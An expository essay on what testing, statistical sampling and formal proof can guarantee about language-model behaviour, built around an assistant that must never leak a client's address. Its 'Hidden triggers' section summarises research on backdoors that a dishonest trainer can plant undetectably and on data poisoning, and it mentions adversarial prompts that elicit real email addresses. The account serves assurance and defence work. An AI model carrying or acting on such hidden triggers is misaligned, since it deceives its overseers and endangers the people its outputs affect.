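# What testing, statistics and proof can guarantee about the behaviour of large language models

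## What a guarantee about a language model says

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies and public bodies use such models to build assistants that answer customers, search records and draft letters. Before deploying an assistant, they usually want some assurance about what it will never write. Testers can run the model on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Statisticians can draw inputs at random and estimate how often the model fails on inputs nobody tried. For some properties of some systems, a mathematical proof can rule out failure. All three approaches are difficult because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try and may answer the same input differently each time.

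Suppose a benefits office installs an assistant that reads clients' records and answers callers' questions. The assistant may discuss payments, deadlines and missing forms, but it must never reveal a client's home address, because some clients are hiding from a former partner. Before launch, the office's contractor runs 10,000 tests, and the assistant passes every one. How much the office has learned depends on how the contractor chose the tests, how it checked the outputs, and exactly what the office wants to claim.

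### From a text to an output

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of typically tens or hundreds of thousands. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens, called the context, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. To produce an answer, a program called the decoder picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

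The context usually holds more than the caller's question. For the benefits assistant, it also contains the office's standing instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the software has fetched from the client's file. "Input" here means the whole context, so two callers who type the same question about different clients give the model different inputs.

How the decoder picks a token depends on a setting called temperature. The model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

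$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy customer-support system with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
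| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The scores are the same in every column. A higher temperature moves probability towards the unlikely tokens, and a lower one concentrates it on the most likely one. A temperature of zero would require dividing by zero, so at that setting software normally picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

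Because the exponential of any number is positive, the formula gives every token some probability at any temperature above zero. The same is true of every string of tokens up to the length limit, including every client's address. Rounding can turn a tiny probability into exactly zero, and many decoders discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Otherwise, a model that samples its answers has some chance of writing anything, so the sensible question is how small that chance is. The chance can also change with the settings. When Nazeri and colleagues repeatedly sampled one model's answers to one prompt, they found no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

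### Properties, oracles and failure rates

A property is a yes-or-no condition that an output should satisfy, and a failure is an output that violates it. The office's property is "contains no client's home address". Someone has to specify the property before any output can count as a failure. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this point about machine learning in general. It says that a system fails by falling short of some requirement, and that people have rarely written down the requirements for language models. The rule about addresses is easy to state, but for vaguer aims such as "harmless", *a non anthropomorphized view of llms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that "we largely fail at describing 'undesirable' except by example", which makes any bound on undesirable outputs hard to calculate.

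A test consists of an input and a way of deciding whether the output passes, called the test oracle. A test suite is a collection of tests. The oracle may be a rule, a person or another model, and a language model used this way is called a judge. For the benefits office, the simplest oracle is a script that searches each answer for the addresses in the database. The script would catch "Flat 3, 14 Mill Lane" but miss "she's at number fourteen on Mill Lane, the third flat". A judge or a human reader would probably notice the second version, though both also make mistakes.

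Even the most rigorous methods leave this gap between the property and the oracle. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) describe a program that computes proven bounds on a model's behaviour. It accepts any oracle that always gives the same verdict on the same response, from a string search to a judge run without randomness. They state that their guarantees are relative to the oracle the user picks. A proof that the script will never find an address therefore covers only what the script counts as an address.

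Two more terms bring in probability. An input distribution assigns a probability to each input the assistant might receive, either in a test or in use. The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from that distribution produces a failure. Because the model may answer one input in several ways, chance enters twice, once in which input arrives and once in which answer the decoder draws. Write $f(x)$ for the probability that the prompt $x$, sampled once, yields a failure (its elicitation probability, when the behaviour in question is a failure) and $P(x)$ for the probability that $x$ arrives. Then

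$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x).$$

A failure rate always describes a system on a particular distribution of inputs. Suppose one call in a thousand comes from someone who claims to be a client's carer and asks the assistant to "read back what you have on file". If the assistant gives away the client's address in half of those calls and in no others, its failure rate is one in 2,000. If such calls became ten times as common, the rate would rise to one in 200 without any change to the assistant.

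### Four claims about 10,000 passed tests

After the contractor's report, people at the office might make any of these claims:

- The testers saw no failure.
- The assistant passed the suite.
- Failures will be rare in use.
- Failure is impossible.

In conversation they blur into one another, but they need quite different support.

The statement that the testers saw no failure is about the past. Supporting it requires a record of the 10,000 outputs and an oracle that can recognise a failure. If the script was the only oracle, the accurate statement is that the script found no stored address in 10,000 answers.

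Whether an assistant passes the suite depends on the pass rule, so the office needs to know that rule, the suite's contents, and the version and settings of the system tested. Some rules tolerate a few failures or allow a second attempt, so an assistant can pass a suite even though the testers saw it fail a test. The number of times each question is asked also matters, since ten thousand tests might be 10,000 questions asked once each or 100 questions asked 100 times each. If a question draws out an address one time in fifty, the assistant has a 98% chance of passing when the contractor asks it once, but only about a 13% chance of passing 100 times in a row. The result may also go out of date, since cloud providers may silently put a new version of a model behind the same name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out.

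A claim that failures will be rare in use is a forecast about calls that nobody has tested. It needs a figure for "rare", tests drawn at random from a known distribution, and some reason to think that callers will send inputs from the same distribution. If the contractor drew its 10,000 questions at random from last year's call logs, statistics can turn the clean result into an upper limit on the failure rate for calls like last year's. If its staff made up the questions, the same result gives no such limit, because they may never have thought of cases like the carer's.

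A claim that a behaviour is impossible covers every input, including the ones an attacker would choose. Testing could establish it only by trying every input, which is infeasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of just 20 tokens. The claim therefore needs a proof, with its assumptions and set of inputs stated explicitly.

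### Two forms of guarantee

The last two claims on the office's list, made precise, become two kinds of guarantee with different logical forms.

A deterministic guarantee is a claim that, under assumptions $A$, no input in the domain $D$ causes a failure. A single input in $D$ that causes a failure makes the claim false. The domain may be as wide as "every text of up to 1,000 tokens" or as narrow as "these twelve menu options", so a guarantee that omits $D$ is incomplete.

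A statistical guarantee has the form "with confidence $c$, at most a share $p$ of inputs from the distribution $P$ lead to failure." The confidence describes how reliable the procedure is. If testers repeatedly drew new random samples and calculated a limit from each, at least 95% of those limits would be correct at 95% confidence. People often confuse the confidence with $p$, which is the limit on the share of failures. For example, suppose testers have 95% confidence that at most one call in a thousand leaks an address. An office that takes 200,000 calls a year could meet that limit and still leak 200 addresses.

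The statistical form also doesn't specify which inputs fail. That may be tolerable for typing errors or awkward phrasing, since the office cares about the total. It is much less tolerable when someone is trying to find an address, because that person will not draw questions at random from last year's logs. *HCC+* (2026), which concerns proofs about how a model's attention mechanism retrieves earlier text, makes the same distinction. Its deterministic guarantees cover every possible query within assumed geometric bounds, while probabilistic ones "do not rule out adversarial inputs". The paper adds that worst-case bounds are necessarily looser than typical-case ones and that neither kind is inherently superior. That seems right in general, but for the address rule the office is mostly worried about the worst case.

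When a model samples its answers, almost any string has some chance of appearing, so the claim that no failure can occur may be false. A useful proof therefore often has to concern a probability, for example by showing that the chance of a failure on a given prompt is below one in a million. Wadhwa and colleagues prove bounds of this type for one prompt at a time, then combine them with statistics over many prompts. One of their tests resembles the benefits office case. They showed models five names with matching email addresses from the published Enron archive, followed by a sixth name, and counted a failure whenever the answer contained any of 3,294 real addresses. They called a prompt risky if it had more than a 10% chance of producing one. They drew 300 prompts at random from a collection that wrapped such requests in adversarial instructions, and proved whether each was risky. From these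 results they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection was risky for each of the five models they examined. The statistics here show that a model is unsafe by giving a lower bound on the share of risky prompts, whereas the benefits office would want an upper bound.

### Repeatable outputs

"Deterministic" has a second meaning in this field, which causes much confusion. Engineers call a model deterministic when the same input always gives the same output. This repeatability doesn't guarantee what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried.

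Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but does not guarantee identical answers to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

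The answers differed because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The order can matter because computers round the results of arithmetic. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A different order can shift the tokens' scores slightly, and where two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores higher. A caller to the benefits office might therefore get a different answer because other people were using the same server. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the arithmetic routines with ones whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower, and in a separate trial, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two versions.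 *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the batch size, so that the standard routines always add in the same order.

Random sampling can also be repeatable. The "random" numbers in a decoder come from an algorithm that starts from a value called the seed, and Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same seed, context and arithmetic produce the same tokens.

Testers have good reasons to want exact repeatability. *LLM-42* (2026) lists safety audits and regression tests (re-runs of old tests after a change) among the jobs that need it. If an assistant is repeatable, one run shows what it will do on that input as long as the model, the settings and the rest of the context stay the same. The 10,000 passed tests then amount to a small deterministic guarantee, whose domain $D$ is exactly the 10,000 inputs the contractor tried and doesn't include any others. If the carer's question isn't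 in the test suite and a repeatable assistant answers it with an address, it will give that address to everyone who asks about that client in the same words.

Testing at temperature zero can also miss failures that the assistant will produce at its working temperature. In the toy table above, greedy decoding always looks up the order, so a tester who used it would never see the system deny a request, though it does so about one time in fifty at temperature 1. Not every operator can choose the setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and some values produce an error.

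Conversely, an assistant whose answers vary from run to run can still have a deterministic guarantee. Suppose the office puts a simple program between the model and the caller, and the program blocks any answer that contains an address exactly as the database stores it. If the program is correct and every answer passes through it, no stored address reaches a caller in that exact form, whatever the question and whichever tokens the decoder samples. An answer that wrote "14 Mill Lane" as "fourteen Mill Lane" would still get through.

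## Why passed tests speak only for the inputs tested

The best-known remark about the limits of testing comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that programmers can use tests "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in a university computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are $2^{54}$ such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed every one to be right.

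A failed test proves that some input causes a failure, whereas a passed test proves only that the benefits assistant gave an acceptable answer to one input on one occasion. If the assistant reveals one address, the claim that it never does so is false, and no number of later passes can make it true. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says that proofs make "forall" claims and tests make "exists" claims.

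*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, gives two exceptions to it. Tests can show that a program has no bugs on the inputs tested, and if there are few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all. If callers to the benefits office could only pick one of twelve menu options, and nothing else in the model's context varied, twelve tests would show whether the assistant handled every option correctly, provided it always gave the same output for the same input.

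### How much of the prompt space a test suite covers

Callers who can type freely have more choice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens is

$$(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}.$$

A billion different tests would cover $10^9/10^{100} = 10^{-91}$ of them.

That figure makes testing look slightly worse than it is, because nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that no caller would send. If only ten tokens make sense at each position, $10^{20}$ prompts remain, and a billion tests would cover one in 100 billion of them. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take about three million years. Real contexts are also much longer than 20 tokens.

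The results of a hand-picked test suite are compatible with almost any behaviour on prompts outside it. The suite's small share of possible prompts need not matter in itself, since opinion pollsters learn a lot from a thousand people in a country of millions. Suppose there are two repeatable assistants, A and B. A never reveals an address. B gives the same answers as A except on one prompt outside the suite, where it reveals the client's address. Both pass all 10,000 tests with identical answers, so any conclusion the office draws from the results alone must apply to both. The office therefore can't conclude from them that either assistant never reveals an address, because that would be false of B. If $N$ possible prompts remain untested, there are $2^N$ ways for the assistant to pass or fail on them, and all of them fit the test results equally well.

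It is often reasonable to dismiss B as contrived, on the grounds that nobody builds assistants that way, but this relies on knowledge of how people build assistants rather than on the test results.

### Assumptions that reach beyond the tests

In the 1970s, computer scientists tried to work out what a tester would have to know in order to conclude from a passed suite that a program is correct. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that a suitable suite can show the absence of errors. Their theorem concerns the criterion by which testers choose a suite, such as "at least 50 questions on each of the office's twelve topics". Many different suites can satisfy one criterion, and Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates the two properties they required of it:

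- A criterion is reliable if all the suites that satisfy it agree, so that the program passes either all of them or none.
- A criterion is valid if, whenever the program fails on some input, it also fails at least one suite that satisfies the criterion.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, a program that passes one suite satisfying it is correct. Suppose the program passes that suite but has an error. Because the criterion is valid, the program fails some other suite that satisfies it. Because the criterion is reliable, the program must then fail every such suite, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

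If the assistant leaks addresses to people who claim to be carers, the criterion of 50 questions per topic is not reliable, because only some of the suites that meet it would include a request for an address from someone who makes that claim. A criterion that allowed only questions about payment dates might be reliable, since the assistant would pass every time, but it would not be valid.

The theorem is correct, but its usefulness depends on showing that a criterion has both properties, and later work made that look much harder. *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (Howden, 1976) calls a set of tests reliable if it exposes an error whenever the program has one. Such a set always exists, because a single failing input is enough for a faulty program and any set will do for a correct one. But Howden proved that no mechanical procedure can find a reliable set for every program.

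Weyuker and Ostrand (1980) gave another reply in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*. Zhu, Hall and May (1997) recount in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* that Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out that, for any given program, every criterion is reliable or valid. If a criterion isn't valid, the program has an error that no permitted suite exposes, so the program passes all of them and the criterion is reliable. For a correct program, every criterion is both. Whether a criterion is any good therefore depends on which faults the program has, and the tester runs tests because those faults are unknown.

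Weyuker and Ostrand proposed dividing a program's inputs into groups. They needed to assume that if the program handles any one input in a group correctly, it handles all of them correctly, so one test per group is enough. Bougé calls this assumption a uniformity hypothesis. It is a claim about untested inputs, so passing the tests can't establish it. Bougé therefore treats testing as a special kind of proof, in which someone first proves that the chosen tests would be sufficient and then runs them.

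Other assumptions can let passed tests guarantee behaviour on untested inputs. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that a finite set of tests can settle whether two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set of programs. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of that set. Language models of a given design form a finite set, but for a model with eight billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), stored in 16 bits each, the set has $2^{128\,\text{billion}}$ members, and the bound, taking the logarithm to base 2, is 128 billion tests. The office would also need a second program in the set that it already knew to be correct.

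Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* covers only control structures that move between a fixed list of states by fixed rules. That description fits a telephone menu well but isn't useful for an assistant that answers free text.

### Sorting numbers and answering questions

For ordinary software, a uniformity hypothesis is often reasonable because someone can read the program and see why it holds. For example, a routine might sort five different numbers by comparing them two at a time and swapping them. It makes the same comparisons and swaps for 3, 1, 2, 5, 4 as for 300, 100, 200, 500, 400, because only the order of the numbers affects the results of the comparisons. Five different numbers can come in 120 orders, so if the routine sorts all 120 correctly, it will sort any list of five different numbers that the computer can compare correctly.

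In this example, 120 tests support a claim about an enormous number of untested inputs, but only because a person has read the code and found that it uses nothing except comparisons. Dijkstra's lecture *On the reliability of programs* describes this as studying a mechanism's structure until one is convinced that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". A reader of the code can also see that the argument covers only lists of five numbers, and that a list of six needs either more tests or a proof about how the routine repeats its steps.

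A tester of the benefits assistant would naturally group questions by meaning, for example putting all requests for a client's address together, but reading the code doesn't show that the model treats such a group alike. The software performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for nearly every prompt, and the differences in behaviour come from billions of weights that no person chose. Two wordings of a question put different numbers into that calculation. Training usually makes the answers similar, but nothing in the code guarantees it. Deciding which questions belong in a group also takes judgement. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether two questions could replace each other in the same context.

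Experiments on rewording have had mixed results. *AlienBench* (2026) scored the novelty of the alien creatures that models invent, then repeated the request in five other wordings, with changes little bigger than "imagine" to "picture" or "creature" to "organism". One model, Mistral Large 4, had mean scores ranging from 5.16 to 7.97. Each rewording produced only ten answers per model, so some of that range is probably chance, and invention may be more sensitive to wording than refusal is. Yes-or-no answers can change too. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes earlier studies in which paraphrasing a political statement sometimes reversed a model's verdict on it. Larger models were generally steadier but still sensitive to wording.

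The best evidence that test results carry over to reworded inputs comes from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026). A model rewrote 285 questions about how to weigh protection against consequences, and two other models threw out any rewrite that changed the question. On the 262 that remained, four models showed no statistically reliable shift. The paper warns that this does not show that arbitrary rewording has no effect. The result is also about averages. A model could reveal an address under one wording and withhold it under another, then do the opposite for a different client, leaving its average unchanged. The office needs every member of the group to behave alike, which is a much stronger condition than a stable average.

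The oracle can have the same weakness. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to judges and found that their verdicts agreed poorly across versions. Human readers rated the versions as highly equivalent, at 76 out of 100 on average, though some may have differed in meaning. Still, rewording the judge's instructions might turn some of the contractor's 10,000 passes into failures, even if the assistant's answers stayed the same.

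### Hidden triggers

Someone could have a reason to build a system like the contrived assistant B. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a system behave differently on inputs carrying a trigger that its maker knows. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval program. The bank tests the program on past applications and finds it accurate. Meanwhile, the company sells applicants a service that tells them how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the program always approves their loans.

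Running more tests would not help the bank. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor of this kind. Without the secret key, no efficient method has more than a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if the tester can run both versions on any input they choose. A tester with unlimited time could still try every input. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. Cryptographers rely on this assumption, though nobody has proved it.

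The same work shows that, for two simple kinds of classifier, no efficient method can tell the altered version from an unaltered one, even with the full description of the network and its training data. The two kinds are classifiers that use a method called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. These proofs rest on other unproved assumptions, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and about finding hidden patterns in random data are hard to solve. The result rules out a general argument that a model has no hidden trigger because efficient testers found none. It doesn't show that anyone can hide a trigger from every possible inspection of a large language model, which is much more complex than either kind of classifier.

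Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can reconstruct the rule that decides what counts as a trigger if the attacker can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Experiments on four language models of seven to nine billion weights agreed with the theory. This is reassuring for an investigator who has already collected examples of the trigger, perhaps after an incident. The benefits office has 10,000 clean results but no examples of a trigger, and Kaneko notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting that one exists. Checking each batch of training data separately can also miss a trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that data with little or no effect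 on a small model by itself could create a hidden trigger once they added harmless examples.

### When the same prompt gets a different answer

When a model samples its answers, a passed test does not show that even the tested input is safe. A question with an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 will almost certainly pass if the contractor asks it once, but if 1,000 callers then ask it word for word, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%.

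A single pass proves only that the elicitation probability $f(x)$ is less than 1, while a single failure proves that it is greater than 0. Randomness therefore weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. If an assistant leaks information once, that is still evidence of a fault even if it doesn't leak in the next 500 runs, but a developer who reruns the prompt once may wrongly conclude that the fault is gone. In principle, almost any output has some tiny chance of appearing, so an observed failure matters because it was probable enough for the testers to encounter it.

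Ordinary servers can give different answers to the same prompt even when the temperature is set to zero. Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers to one prompt this way. The answer can change with the size of the batch, the group of requests the server processes together, which no individual caller can see or control. If the set of simultaneous requests is the same, the server's results are repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab also multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers had given, that the variation arises because the chip's parallel processors can finish their work in an unpredictable order.

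The input to a temperature-zero test includes the load on the server as well as the prompt, so a strict statement of what the test shows would have to specify that load. If the contractor ran the tests at night, the results may not show how the model will behave when the server is busy on Monday morning.

The lab's batch-independent routines made matrix multiplication, which is most of the work, about 20% slower than the standard ones. According to *LLM-42*, two widely used server programs, SGLang and vLLM, have since adopted this approach. The paper also reports that when one user's request needed repeatable output, every request in the batch had to go through the slower routines, and the server's throughput fell by 56%. It suggests that this may be why operators mostly use repeatable modes for debugging and verification and seldom for serving the public.

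*CoRun* (2026) makes tokens repeatable by controlling the size and shape of the calculations the server runs, and it handled 15% to 324% more work than the earlier fix on three large models. *Vosti* (2026) points out that repeatable output also requires the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results to pass the same data to the arithmetic routines every time. An office that tests in a repeatable mode and then serves callers in a faster one can't assume that even its 10,000 tested prompts will get the same answers.

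### What tests are still good for

Dijkstra grants in his lecture that testing shows the presence of bugs "very effectively", which is a great help to the benefits office. Anyone can read and check a leaked address in a test log. Keles has more confidence in a reported bug than in an announcement that a system has been formally verified, because a proof depends on definitions and models of the system that are hard for an outsider to check. A test that finds the carer problem before launch may protect someone in hiding, even if it leaves open how the model responds to other prompts.

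Once testers have found a failure, they can keep the prompt and run it again after every change to the model or its instructions. For the carer's question, the office should keep several rewordings and run each many times, since a repair might work for only one phrasing and a single pass is weak evidence when the model samples its answers. If the leak comes back after an update, the office knows that the new version has the fault.

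Random sampling also justifies conclusions about untested inputs. These conclusions don't require the assistant to treat similar prompts alike, because they rely on how the prompts were drawn. Sampling can support an upper limit on the failure rate, but the assistant may still fail on rare inputs, including any trigger that somebody has hidden.

Testers who choose their prompts by hand have no such connection. Zhu and colleagues report that after Howden's proof, researchers mostly stopped looking for ideal criteria and turned to practical approximations, such as requiring a test suite to run every statement of a program at least once.

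## What coverage figures measure and whether they predict faults

Statement coverage measures how close a test suite comes to running every statement of a program. If a program has 200 statements and the suite runs 180 of them, statement coverage is 90%. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions. A line that begins "if the client is over 65" has two outcomes, true and false, and a suite covers both only if its tests include a client who is over 65 and one who is not.

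To measure mutation coverage, a tool makes mutants, which are copies of the program with one small fault in each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A test suite kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original program. The mutation score is the share of mutants the suite kills. A test that runs a line without checking the result counts fully towards statement coverage for that line but kills almost no mutants.

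Suppose the benefits office has a function that calculates a client's average payment:

```
def average_payment(total, n):
    return total / n
```

One test, with a total of 300 and three payments, runs the function's only statement, which divides the total by the number of payments. The function has no branches, so branch coverage is complete too. The same test kills the mutants that multiply, add or subtract instead of dividing, because 900, 303 and 297 all differ from 100. Yet the function crashes for any client who has received no payments, because it divides by zero. The programmer forgot to check for that case, and none of the three kinds of coverage detects missing code.

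### Does higher coverage find more faults?

A suite can't find a fault in code it never runs, so a low coverage figure is a clear warning. It is less clear how much reassurance a high figure offers. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied this in five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 suites at random from the developers' own tests, then measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed, using mutants as a stand-in for real faults.

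Adding tests to a suite tends to raise both its coverage and the number of mutants it kills, so the two would rise together even if coverage had no value of its own. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore made 1,000 suites at each of several sizes (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on) and compared suites of the same size. They measured correlation with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if ranking the suites by coverage and by mutants killed gives the same order, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

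When test suites of all sizes were analysed together, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95. Among suites of equal size it was always lower. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size and the type of coverage. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell to roughly zero. Stricter types of coverage, including one very similar to the type that US aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software, did no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but is a poor target.

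The study's mutants were an imperfect stand-in for real faults. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. For example, if a loop counts up from 0 by one, changing its stopping condition from "equals 10" to "is at least 10" makes no difference. Checking thousands of mutants by hand is impractical, so the study treated every mutant that the developers' full test suite missed as equivalent to the original. In one program, 35% of the mutants fell into this group.

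Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which criticises the practice of fixing a suite's size. The paper points out that developers don't set out to write exactly 30 tests. They may add a test because some code lacks one, which makes the suite larger. If coverage helps by prompting people to write more tests, comparing only suites of equal size removes part of the benefit the researchers want to measure.

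Chen and colleagues imitated a developer guided by coverage. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they built test suites one test at a time, keeping a test only if it covered something new. These suites were more likely to expose the fault than random suites of the same size. Once coverage was complete, adding tests that caught new mutants (copies of the program with small deliberate changes) worked better than starting again with coverage or adding tests at random. Google's developers already combined coverage and mutants in a similar way.

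I think these results are compatible.

 Coverage is a reasonable guide to which test to write next, while a high final percentage is weak evidence that few faults remain.

### When language models write both the code and the tests

Those studies used human-written programs. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) asked whether coverage still helps when language models write both the program and its tests. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 solutions to Python tasks from four benchmarks. The researchers compared the solutions' outputs with those of reference programs and found 73,785 solutions to be faulty.

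Many of the faults were so obvious that almost any test would expose them. The researchers kept only faults that fewer than a quarter of their tests exposed. From these, they kept the one that was hardest to expose for each model on each task, which left 6,066 faults. For each fault and each type of coverage, they assembled 100 suites from a pool of model-written tests. They picked tests at random, kept those that raised coverage, and stopped when the suite's coverage matched the whole pool's. This gave between 9,100 and 392,500 simulated suites per benchmark for each type of coverage.

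The study distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program's output differ from the reference program's. It detects the fault only if its oracle, the expected answer written into the test, also shows that the output is wrong. On average, suites with full statement coverage (relative to the pool) triggered 32.9% of the faults, those with full branch coverage 38.9%, and those chosen by mutation 32.2%. All three kinds of suite detected only about 1–2%.

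A test can trigger a fault without detecting it. Suppose a function should count the working days before a deadline but wrongly includes Saturdays. A test with a deadline just after a weekend triggers the fault. But if a model wrote the test and worked out the expected answer from the faulty code, that answer will also include Saturday and the test will pass. Hamidi and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding the code and having a model write the expected answers from the task description. For suites chosen by mutation, detection rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by about 6.6 percentage points on average, but it never reached 30%. Detection did not change for suites chosen by the other two types of coverage, which is surprising because better expected answers should help any suite that triggers a fault.

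The researchers selected these faults for being hard to find, so the rates don't apply to typical code. Even so, tests chosen by coverage triggered only a few more of these faults than the same number of tests chosen at random. The difference between triggering a fault and detecting it also matters for the benefits office, because its script would pass a leaked address written out in words. A coverage figure for the questions would not depend on how good the oracle was.

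### Counting neurons instead of branches

The software that runs a language model also has statements and branches, such as the check for an end marker. But its calculations follow the same sequence for nearly every prompt, so one ordinary question covers most of the code, and the contractor's other 9,999 tests would hardly change the coverage figure. Statement and branch coverage don't measure the numbers that pass through those calculations.

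Researchers tried to fill this gap by counting neurons. A neuron is a unit in the network that computes a number, its activation, from other numbers in the network. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced the idea that a good suite should activate as many neurons as possible. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a general formula that covers DeepXplore's measure and many later ones:

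$$\text{coverage}(f, D) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \varphi\big(f(u, D)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $D$ is the test suite and $U$ is the set of units to cover, which may be single neurons or groups of neurons. The rule $\varphi$ turns $f(u, D)$, the values that unit $u$ takes when the network processes the suite, into a score.

In the threshold version from DeepXplore, each unit is one neuron. The rule $\varphi$ gives 1 if the neuron's activation reaches a chosen threshold $t$ on at least one test, and 0 otherwise. In a network with four neurons and a threshold of 0.5, a prompt that produces the activations 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 covers the first and third neurons. A second prompt that produces 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1 also covers the second neuron, which brings the total coverage to 75%.

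This measure is easy to satisfy. Two prompts that each activate a different half of the neurons reach 100% coverage, however many neurons there are. But $m$ neurons that can each be on or off have $2^m$ possible patterns, so in a large network those two prompts try only a tiny fraction of them.

A later measure called NLC looks at how neurons vary together. For each layer of the network, it calculates the covariance of every pair of neurons, including each neuron paired with itself, and adds up the absolute values:

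$$\text{NLC}(f, D) = \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{i,j} \left|\operatorname{cov}(n_i, n_j)\right|$$

The covariance of two neurons is the average, over the test suite, of the product of their deviations from their means. It is large when the suite makes both neurons vary widely and together. However, adding a test much like the existing ones can reduce the variation and so lower the score. A variant, NLC+, ignores tests that would lower the score, but its result depends on the order of the tests.

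### What neuron coverage detects

Ren and colleagues tried seven of these measures on six language models (BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5) with between 12 million and seven billion weights. The tasks were classifying news, judging sentiment, matching questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, translating and summarising. All the models are old and small by the standards of late 2026. The researchers also needed the models' internal activations, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide.

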